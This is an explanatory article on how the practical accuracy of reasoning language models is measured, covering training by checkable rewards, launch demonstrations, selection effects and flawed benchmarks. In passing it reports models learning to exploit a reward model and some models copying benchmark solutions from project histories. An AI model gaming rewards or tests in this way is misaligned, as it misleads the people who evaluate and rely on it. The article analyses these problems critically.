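# Testing the practical accuracy of reasoning language models

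## What does practical accuracy mean for a reasoning model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on these models, how to treat a rash, contest a parking fine or descale a boiler, and some act on the answers. Practical accuracy is the degree to which the statements in an answer are true and a person who follows it gets the result they wanted.

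A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long working-out, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety document published alongside the model o1, described o1 this way. Nearly two years later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeated the description almost word for word. According to both cards, the models learn by reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, and they can write a long internal chain of thought before they reply.

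A user may not know whether a reasoning model will answer their question. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5 launched in August 2025 with a router that sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model.

### How a reasoning model learns

Developers taught earlier chatbots mostly through sample answers and people's preferences. After a model had learned to predict text from a huge collection of documents, developers gave it sample answers to imitate. People then compared pairs of its answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learned from these comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. Developers then tuned the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

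In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind of attempt that scored well. The typical training of a reasoning model differs in that much of the score comes from checks a program can run, such as whether a maths answer matches the known result or a piece of code passes its tests. The central idea of *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, is to check the final answer without checking the steps that led to it.

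The Chinese company DeepSeek published the details of its own version in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The model attempted each question 16 times. Leaving aside a second reward for correct layout, an attempt scored 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The training program then subtracted the group's average score from each attempt's score and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program then adjusts the model to make the four right attempts, including their working, more likely and the other twelve less likely. If all 16 attempts are right, or all 16 are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

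Training doesn't grade the reasoning, so a muddled argument that happens to reach the right number earns the same reward as a sound one. The method still works. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong American school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its chains of thought grew longer without anyone asking for length.

Users see the final answer, sometimes with a summary of the chain of thought. In 2024, OpenAI considered it an open research question whether the full chain reflects how the model arrived at its answer, so even a reader who studied the full chain could not treat it as proof that the answer was sound.

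### Why success on checkable problems need not carry over

A training program can reward a correct answer only if it can check the answer. A request for help with a damp wall has no reference answer or test cases. The advice works if the wall dries, but that happens weeks later in somebody's house, where no training program can observe it. Rewards that a program can compute "usually capture only a narrow notion of quality", according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Tasks that depend on context or taste still need human feedback.

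DeepSeek's results show the gap within a single model. One stage of training focused on reasoning raised its score on the same mathematics examination from 59.0% to 74.0%. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to open-ended requests with those of another model, that stage raised the score only from 50.1 to 55.8, and on a similar test called Arena-Hard the score fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The AlpacaEval score reached 87.6 only after Guo and colleagues added general training material and rewarded answers that a reward model preferred.

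Those stages differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference caused what. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used one small model, one training recipe and 5,000 prompts per run, and varied only the kind of prompt and the source of the score. Training on automatically checked maths raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9. Training instead on chat requests, scored by a reward model, raised it to 61.2. The chat-trained model also scored 79.2% on a standard set of maths problems, almost matching the maths-trained model's 79.8%.

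So some improvement carries over from checkable problems to open-ended ones, but much less than direct training gives. I would not rely on the exact numbers, because the models were tiny by commercial standards, they ran without lengthy reasoning, and a different AI judge gave much lower scores (8.9 and 21.9), though in the same order. AlpacaEval also measures which answer a judge prefers, and any judge can prefer advice that would fail.

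Where no automatic check exists, developers usually reward the model based on preference instead. Guo and colleagues found that with too many steps of this training, the model could learn to exploit the reward model, scoring well without answering better, so they used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in their final round. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) instead recasts open-ended tasks as multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark. However, picking the best of several finished answers is a different skill from writing one that works.

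Reasoning models may still give very good advice, because developers reward more than maths and code. For GPT-5, OpenAI also used a score for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as a training signal. It also gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting what it could not do. But a model's maths score isn't evidence that its advice is good, so someone has to test the advice itself.

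### True sentences, failed advice

Testing advice means looking for factual errors and practical errors. A factual error is a statement about the world that is false or that its cited source does not support. A practical error is a fault that stops a person who follows the answer from reaching their goal, even if every sentence in the answer is true.

Suppose a woman has a flight at 6.30 on a Sunday morning and asks a chatbot how to get to the airport by public transport. The chatbot replies that the airport train leaves from the central station, that the ride takes 35 minutes, that trains run every 20 minutes during the day and that the airline closes its desk 45 minutes before departure. All of this is true, but the answer omits that the first train on Sundays leaves at 6.10, and she misses her flight.

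A fact checker would find no false statements in that answer, because the error is an omission. The same text would have been adequate for someone travelling on a Tuesday afternoon, so finding the error requires knowing what this person was trying to do and when. She had asked because she didn't know the timetable, so she could not easily have noticed the omission herself. If the answer had also given the wrong year for the station's opening, that factual error would not have affected her journey.

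By describing the train, the answer arguably implies that the train will get her there, which is false. This makes little difference to the number of errors counted, because fact-checking usually breaks an answer into separate statements. For some of its GPT-5 tests, OpenAI had another model, o3, list the factual claims in an answer, then look them up on the web in batches of ten and mark each one true, false or unsure. An implication counts in such a test only if the model lists it as a claim. Some practical errors only waste time, but those that defeat the goal or make the instructions unusable are critical failures.

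### Claims, responses and completed tasks

Accuracy figures for reasoning models come at three levels, and the same model can look excellent at one and poor at another.

A claim is a single statement that is either true or false, and the claim-level error rate is the share of claims that are false. The response-level error rate is the share of whole answers that contain at least one error. The task-level success rate is the share of attempts in which the person following the answer reaches the goal.

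Definitions of an error can differ even within one company. When OpenAI measured GPT-5's accuracy in everyday ChatGPT conversations, it counted both minor and major errors in individual claims, but counted a whole response as faulty only if it contained a major error. For GPT-6 Astra, it counted a response as faulty if it contained any error, so the two response-level figures are not directly comparable.

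Even when a model rarely makes a false claim, its long answers can often contain an error. If 1% of its claims are false and errors are independent, meaning that one false claim makes another neither more nor less likely, an answer with 40 claims is free of error with probability 0.99^40, or about 0.67. It therefore has about a 33% chance of containing at least one error. In general, for an error rate *p* and an answer of *n* claims, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

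| Share of claims that are false | 10 claims | 40 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 33.1% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 87.1% | 99.4% |

*Chance that an answer contains at least one false claim, if errors are independent.*

A model that gets 99 of every 100 claims right would thus say something false in about a third of answers of this length. To reduce that to one answer in twenty, it could make only about one false claim in 780.

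Longer answers can also offset an improvement in the accuracy of individual claims. If a developer cuts the share of false claims from 1% to 0.8%, but the typical answer grows from 40 claims to 50, the chance of an error somewhere in the answer is still 33%. Something similar happened with GPT-5.5. Its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, yet its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) attributes this to the newer model making more claims per response. The test used conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, so it covers difficult cases rather than ordinary traffic.

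The 33% is only a guide, because real errors cluster. One wrong assumption early in an answer can produce five false statements further down, and answers about obscure subjects will contain more errors than answers about famous ones. With 40 claims per answer and 1% of them false, an answer contains 0.4 false claims on average, but the share of answers with an error depends on how those false claims are distributed. If every faulty answer held exactly one false claim, 40% of answers would be faulty. If the false claims were all in answers that were entirely false, only 1% would be. If all the errors were in one answer out of ten, and a tenth of the claims in those answers were false, just under 10% of all answers would contain an error. Clustering therefore makes the average reader less likely to get a faulty answer, but readers who ask hard questions are more likely to get one.

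Published figures rarely show how much errors cluster within responses. In *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the reasoning model's responses contained seven or eight claims each, and 4.5% of the claims were wrong. If errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one, but the chart's figure is 4.8%. Clustering may explain some of the difference, but the 4.8% also excludes minor errors, and readers can't separate the two effects using the chart.

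There is no formula of this kind for calculating task completion from responses. The traveller missed her plane even though the airport answer had no false claims, and an answer with a wrong date may still help someone complete their task. Measuring task completion requires finding out what happens when a person uses the answer.

Evidence on how reasoning models perform comes from four sources. In a curated demonstration, a model's maker chooses an example of its output to show. OpenAI did this in December 2024 with a video in which o1 wrote instructions for a birdhouse. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, which researchers use to compare models. In human review, people judge a model's answers, either as expert reviewers trained or practising in the relevant field or as lay reviewers without that training. In a trial with users, people try to reach a goal with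 the model's help, and researchers record whether they succeed.

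## What can a curated demonstration tell us?

OpenAI published the birdhouse video when it released o1 to paying users in December 2024. In it, a user uploads a picture of a wooden birdhouse and asks the model how to build a similar one. The model works on the problem briefly, then writes what looks like a complete set of instructions, including materials, tools and an estimated cost.

The instructions are almost useless. They list paint, glue and sealant in inches. They give dimensions for the front panel but no other part. They include a step for cutting a piece of sandpaper to a different size, for no apparent reason. Elsewhere o1 wrote "the exact dimensions are as follows" but didn't give any.

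James Filus, the director of the Institute of Carpenters, a British trade body, found more faults. o1 listed nails among the materials but no hammer among the tools. He thought the cost would be "nowhere near" the $20 to $50 that o1 estimated. o1's advice for the opening roof was to install a small hinge, which he thought hardly covered "perhaps the most complex part of the design". He wrote that "you would know just as much about building the birdhouse from the image" as from the text.

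A fact checker might have caught the error in the cost estimate, but the missing dimensions matter much more. A front panel gives the height and width of the house but not its depth, so a builder can't cut the sides, the floor or the roof, which makes the omission a critical failure. The preview version of the same model had, by OpenAI's figures, answered 78% of PhD-level science questions correctly.

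The video is out of date as a measure of what models can do, since several generations have followed o1. But companies still introduce models with chosen examples. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes demonstration clips that a footnote describes as edited excerpts.

### Errors by the model and errors by the presenters

A launch can go wrong in the model's output or in what the company claims about it. The model made the error in the birdhouse instructions, and OpenAI failed to catch it. In 2023, Google likewise failed to catch an error by its chatbot Bard. An advert for Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with a discovery the telescope had not made, and Google's share price plunged.

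OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 had errors of both sorts. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told livestream viewers that using GPT-5 was like talking to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". In the first demonstration, a presenter asked for a refresher on the Bernoulli effect, the link between faster flow and lower pressure in a fluid, and on why aeroplanes are shaped the way they are. GPT-5 answered that air passing over the curved top of a wing has to travel farther in the same amount of time, so it moves faster and the pressure above the wing drops. According to Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*, an automatic transcript of the event, the presenter said the question was simple enough for GPT-5 to answer without extra thinking. The error is therefore better evidence about the model's fast mode than about its reasoning.

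Viewers argued about whether it was a fault. Holger Babinsky, an aerodynamicist at Cambridge, had rejected this explanation of lift years earlier. The air above the wing doesn't have to arrive at the same time as the air below it, and in fact it arrives first. "It's the curvature that creates lift, not the distance", he explained in a University of Cambridge article.

GPT-5's answer contained a factual error, though a fairly mild one. Its defenders replied that the answer was a simplification fit for a child's homework, and they had a point. Air does move faster over the top of a wing, as The Independent noted in its report on Babinsky's wind-tunnel experiment, and the pressure there is lower. Babinsky granted in *How do wings work?* that the popular explanation "gives the correct answer", though he called the physical argument behind it nonsensical. But GPT-5 added a false premise rather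 than just leaving out detail, so a parent who repeated its answer would have taught the child the right conclusion for a wrong reason.

The charts in the same livestream were worse. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out that on a chart of coding scores, the bar for 69.1% was the same height as the bar for 30.8%, and the bar for 52.8% was taller than both. Landymore's *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors* (2025) reported that 52.8% was GPT-5's score and 69.1% was its predecessor o3's, so the chart made GPT-5's lower score look higher. On a chart about deception, the bar for 50.0 was shorter than the bar for 47.4.

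Many people assumed that GPT-5 had drawn the charts. Altman blamed tired staff working late. He said the coding figures were accurate but the bars were wrong, while another slide had wrong numbers. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* observed that the public has only his word for this. The charts suggest that nobody checked the slides carefully, but if Altman is right, they are not evidence of how accurate GPT-5's answers are.

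Presenters can also misdescribe a real output. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025), the model had found existing answers on the internet. Finding a forgotten proof may be useful to a mathematician, but it is a different achievement from writing a new one.

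### When the demonstration and the product differ

Sometimes a demonstration's output is correct and honestly described, yet users cannot get the same result. In December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, its next reasoning model after o1. The non-profit ARC Prize had tested the preview on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported scores on 100 puzzles of 75.7% with 6 runs per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. It put the cost per puzzle at about $26 with 6 runs and $4,560 with 1,024. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training set.

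Four months later OpenAI released o3, and ARC Prize tested it again. It scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the preview, adapted for chat and products, and did not offer as much computing power. In *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, the critic Gary Marcus concluded that nobody should take OpenAI's video presentations seriously until outsiders have vetted them. That seems too harsh for this case, since an outside organisation ran the December test and published its conditions. His complaint still holds for anyone who watched the December livestream and expected to use that system in April.

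Results can be selected without anyone choosing them, as happened with the released o3 at its high setting. The model returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those were right. But the answers that came back first were more often correct, and the missing puzzles tended to be harder. The score on all 100 puzzles would be about 30% if every missing answer counted as wrong, and about 93% if every one would have been right. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard. These scores are also out of date, as OpenAI now reports 98.5% for GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark.

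With Astra, the dispute moved from the model to the software around it. ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark, consists of small turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. The harness, the program that connects a model to the test, determines what the model can remember between moves. On the day of the launch, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it keep notes. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

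OpenAI put the 99.9% at the top of its launch page and compared it with 7.8% for its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote mentions the changed settings. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which the new model scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out the mismatch, after TNW had published the same comparison in its own launch coverage.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for its preferred harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explained that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the conversation grew too long. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product Codex do neither. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The 99.9% may therefore be closer to what a user of those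 products would see, while the 62.7% is better for comparing companies. But by the same argument, Sol's 7.8% was too low, so it is a poor comparison for the 99.9%.

Reasoning effort also affected the score. Across six effort settings, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the other one. OpenAI's page lists the maximum score at any effort. That choice hardly affects the headline figure, but it would have mattered greatly under the standard harness, where a user at the low setting would have got less than a third of the best score.

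### How selection weakens the evidence

A company that runs a prompt ten times can publish only the best result. Suppose one model succeeds on 20% of attempts and another on 90%, and that attempts are independent. The weaker model fails all ten times with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so it produces at least one success about 89% of the time. The stronger model almost certainly does too.

A viewer can learn very little from one good clip about which of the two models made it. The better model is only about 1.1 times as likely as the other to produce such a clip (1 divided by 0.89). If the two models seemed equally likely beforehand, the clip raises the chance that it came from the better one from 50% to 53%. A success on a single unselected attempt would be 4.5 times as likely from the better model (0.9 divided by 0.2) and would raise the chance to 82%.

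| Attempts before choosing | 20% model has a good take | 90% model has a good take | Odds in favour of the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 4.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 49% | 99.9% | 2.0 to 1 |
| 5 | 67% | almost 100% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 89% | almost 100% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 20 | 99% | almost 100% | 1.01 to 1 |

*What one good take is worth as evidence, if attempts are independent and the presenter shows a success whenever there is one.*

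Real attempts at a task are not independent, so extra attempts help less than the formula predicts. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in a single attempt on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does from its compiled form. If every attempt at every task had an independent 55.9% chance of success, Sol would have solved about 96% of tasks within four attempts (1 − 0.441^4). It solved 68.7%, evidently because it repeatedly fails the same tasks.

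This doesn't make demonstrations safer, because presenters choose the task as well as which attempt to show. A model that always succeeds on one kind of task in five and always fails on the other four has an average success rate of 20%. But a presenter who rehearses will find a task that works and can then show it live, without cuts, repeatedly, so the audience would never see the model fail. For the same reason, repeating a demonstration's prompt shows only how reliable the model is on that prompt.

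Viewers of the GPT-5 livestream saw some of this selection. A presenter pasted the same prompt for a French-learning web app into several browser tabs, explaining that the answers vary a lot and that he likes to pick the one he prefers. The first app worked. He then opened others and called one "not my favorite". This was more informative than a single polished clip would have been, because the audience saw how much the results varied.

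### What it means when a failure survives

A company choosing which demonstrations to publish should leave out the failures, so a failure in a published video is odd. Perhaps nobody tried to follow the birdhouse instructions. Perhaps someone noticed the missing dimensions and decided that viewers wouldn't care. Or perhaps every take had faults and the launch date was fixed. Any of these would point to a weakness in how the company checked its material or decided what to release.

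A small calculation shows how strong the hint is. Let *e* be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, and let *f* be the reviewers' false acceptance rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that they accept as right. Suppose the staff keep recording until they accept a take, and never reject a right answer. The chance that the published take is wrong is then

*ef* / (*ef* + 1 − *e*).

If a model is wrong half the time and reviewers let through 5% of its wrong answers, about 5% of the published clips would be faulty. If the reviewers accepted everything, 50% would be faulty, about ten times the rate with careful review.

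The same clip tells us much less about the model's error rate. About 10% of published clips will be faulty if a model is wrong 10% of the time and nobody checks its answers, but also if it is wrong 80% of the time and reviewers catch 97% of its errors. Without knowing how well OpenAI's staff checked the birdhouse video, nobody can infer from it how often o1 gave bad instructions.

Critics also select their examples, as when a newspaper reports a launch video that contains a mistake and ignores those that don't. Even if 99% of demonstrations were sound, a set of 50 would contain at least one faulty one about 40% of the time (1 − 0.99^50), and the press would report that one. The birdhouse, the telescope and the wing are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how common such failures are.

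The wing answer may have got through simply because the mistake is common. When Babinsky starts his talks with the wrong explanation, about 95% of the audience say they have heard it and only a handful know that it is wrong, according to the University of Cambridge's *Airflow across a wing*. A presenter with no training in aerodynamics would probably have judged GPT-5's answer correct because it matched what they had learned at school. Careful reading and another rehearsal in front of the same colleagues don't help much against that kind of error.

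### What a demonstration can prove

A good demonstration proves that a result is possible, and for some purposes that is enough. When OpenAI launched Astra, it published a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186, and said that Astra had helped establish it. The best earlier bound was 240. Mathematicians can check the proof line by line, and if it is correct, it doesn't matter how many times the model failed first.

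How useful it is to know that a model can do a task depends on how easily the user can check each attempt. A programmer who can run the code and see whether it works may be happy with a model that succeeds one time in five, but a patient asking about a drug dose would not be. Household advice is rarely easy to check. Someone building a birdhouse gets one answer and can't tell whether it is good before cutting the wood, so it doesn't help them to know that the model could have given a better one.

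Demonstrations also let outsiders inspect a whole output. A carpenter cannot judge a model's instructions from a benchmark score of 78%. The birdhouse video gave Filus the full instructions, and he found faults that no existing score had captured. ARC Prize similarly published the prompt and the o3 preview's attempts from its most expensive test, and asked readers to study the puzzles the model could not solve.

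A single failure can also refute a claim, if the claim is broad enough. Altman described GPT-5 as an expert "in anything". If an expert is supposed to get the basics right, one wrong answer about wings refutes that description, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5 was right 80% or 99% of the time.

### What a company should disclose

The most useful missing number is how many attempts the company made. OpenAI published this number for many of the pictures in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), which prints the prompts and uses labels such as "Best of 8", "Best of ~16" or "Best of 1". A reader who knows that a picture was the best of eight can discount it. The label would be better if it also gave the number of acceptable results, because "Best of 8" could mean that the other seven attempts failed or that all eight succeeded.

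Reporting how many attempts succeeded recovers nearly all the evidence lost by showing only the best one. One successful take chosen from ten favours the 90% model over the 20% model by only 1.1 to 1. A report that nine of the ten takes succeeded favours it by about 95,000 to 1, if the attempts are independent. The company has already made the ten attempts, so reporting the count takes almost no extra work.

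Readers also need the exact prompt, including any hidden instructions, and the settings (model version, reasoning effort, tools and harness). The two ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much the harness alone can change a result. The full output should be available next to the edited clip, since editing can easily hide an omission, such as a missing dimension. If a company later changes a published figure, it should record the change. TNW reported, citing Fortune, that OpenAI changed five figures on the Astra launch page after publication, including a hallucination rate that went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and proposed that companies state what changed whenever they revise a score.

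Outsiders can repeat a demonstration if they have the prompt and settings. They tried this with o1's preview version in September 2024, using a logic puzzle from OpenAI's own demonstration. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI’s New “Strawberry” AI Is Still Making Idiotic Mistakes* that one user got a wrong answer 75% of the time. This is a single report from social media that doesn't give the number of runs, so it deserves little weight. Such a high error rate is still compatible with a successful demonstration, since a model that is right a quarter of the time would have a 94% chance of giving a presenter at least one correct answer in ten tries.

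Repeat runs of a company's own prompt can't correct for its choice of task. Correcting for that requires somebody outside the company to choose the tasks before the model attempts them, and the company to publish every result. For example, a carpenter could submit twenty small projects, and the launch video could show three drawn at random. The runs should also use the model that customers will get, because a demonstrated model may differ from the released one, as o3 preview did.

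## Why can a model score well on benchmarks and still fail in use?

A benchmark avoids much of the selection that weakens a demonstration, because its makers choose the tasks in advance and count every result. A good score can still mislead if the answer key contains errors, the model met the questions during training, or the marking doesn't count faults that would matter to a user. Even an accurate score may measure a different skill from the one the user needs, as with the 78% on science questions that preceded the birdhouse.

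### Wrong answer keys and broken tests

Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI. Nearly all the problems are private, and a model gets a point only for a correct final answer. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records a higher final count, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed in the June update, together 42% of the original 350.

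The errors had made models look worse than they were. All models scored higher on the corrected version, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). When the key to a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point, and a model that answers wrongly will seldom match the key's wrong answer. If a fifth of the answers in a key were wrong, a perfect model would score about 80%. A score well above that would raise the suspicion that the model had seen the key, since that is the easiest way to reproduce its mistakes.

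Coding benchmarks can go wrong in a similar way. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from the history of public software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a change to the code). A program then runs tests that the model has not seen, and the patch counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove faulty ones, but many faulty tasks remained. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix.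 For example, one set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

OpenAI audited the tasks a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It does mean that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or about 16%, are faulty. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so if those 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, models were already close to the highest legitimate score.

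OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and a review by engineers found 249. A separate audit by an individual, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

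Some of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro raise scores. Where the tests check too little, an incomplete fix can pass, and the engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. The best models had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach that score. It might pass them because the tests are lax, or by guessing the unstated requirements or finding the answer somewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Because some faults raise scores and others lower them, nobody can tell from the 80.3% alone whether it is too high or too low.

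The way organisers choose questions can also introduce errors into a benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 PhD-level questions, was designed so that the best models of the time would fail. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used its own agent and outside experts to check the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% were open to interpretation. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes FutureHouse's own figure for contradicted answers, which was 29%, give or take 3.7 points. An answer that conflicts with a published paper may still be right, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology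 answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

Ríos traces the errors to how the questions were selected, and a small calculation shows why that is plausible. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and that models get 80% of the sound questions right. If organisers keep only the questions that models fail, they will keep a fifth of the sound ones but nearly all of the faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions then rises from 5% to about 21%.

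As models improve on any benchmark, they fail fewer of its sound questions, so faults in the test account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

### Questions the model has seen, and details it has not

A model whose training text included a benchmark's questions and answers may score well by recalling them, a problem known as contamination. To look for it in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each task, varying its approach to draw out memorized details. All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both, including the line numbers, from only a task's identification code.

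Contamination can also hide the effect of a broken test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 named the option in its chain of thought, along with roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI's examples show that models remembered some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores.

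Private questions prevent this kind of copying, but a model may still depend on questions having their usual form. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested this with 60 private graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one correct answer. He made a second version of every problem by adding a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but changes neither the method nor the answer. The typical problem was 226 words long, and the typical red herring was 37. He asked each version with and without a request for a complete explanation.

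Thirty-eight models answered all four versions of every problem five times, which gave 45,402 usable responses. Another model, Grok 4.3, graded them against the correct answers, and a second AI grader agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample. The models were right 58.7% of the time without the red herring, and adding it lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with it, and the most affected lost 27.3 points. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not noticeably reduce the drop from the red herring.

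The 17 models that reason by default fell from 66.5% to 55.1%, and the five with no reasoning mode fell from 44.3% to 30.4%. Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection, and in percentage points the two losses are too close to tell apart. But the reasoning models lost about a sixth of their correct answers, while the others lost almost a third, so a user is still better off with a reasoning model.

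The finding about confidence is weaker than the title suggests. Akimitsu asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. They rated the versions with a red herring 0.18 points easier, but a difference that large could fairly easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.071). A difficulty rating also doesn't measure how sure a model is of its answer. The red herring lowered accuracy most on the problems that the models had rated easiest, by 17.6 points, compared with 6.1 points on those rated hardest. Part of this gap arose because in 42% of the hardest-rated cases the model never got the problem right even without the red herring, so its accuracy could not fall. When Akimitsu removed such cases, the pattern became weaker.

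Irrelevant details mislead people too, so the drop doesn't prove that the models were relying on memorised patterns. The cause hardly matters to users, though. Exam questions usually contain little beyond what the solver needs, whereas someone asking about a damp wall may mention that they repainted last spring, that the neighbours have new gutters and that the landlord is slow to reply. Some of these details are relevant and some aren't, and the person is asking partly because they can't tell which. If models lose accuracy whenever a question contains something irrelevant, their scores on exam questions will overstate their accuracy on questions like this.

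### Code that passes the tests but fails review

Most benchmarks score only what a program can check. In FrontierMath, a model gets no credit for a good argument with a mistake at the end, and a missing answer scores the same as a wrong one, which rewards guessing. Programming tests show whether code does certain things, but a project's maintainers also care whether others can read it and whether it interferes with anything else.

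METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared automated tests with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's code passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points either way. METR's staff then read 15 of the patches, each for a different task, and judged that none was fit to add to the project as it stood.

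Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and one didn't do its main job properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each of them. That is much less than 1.3 hours, so the patches were still useful. But the sample is tiny, and the reviewers were METR staff, who may have been stricter or more lenient than the people who run the projects.

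METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) fixed both problems. Four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 patches by five models for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Maintainers evidently disagree with each other or change their minds, so METR adjusted the models' results for this. If they accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%, since 34 is half of 68.

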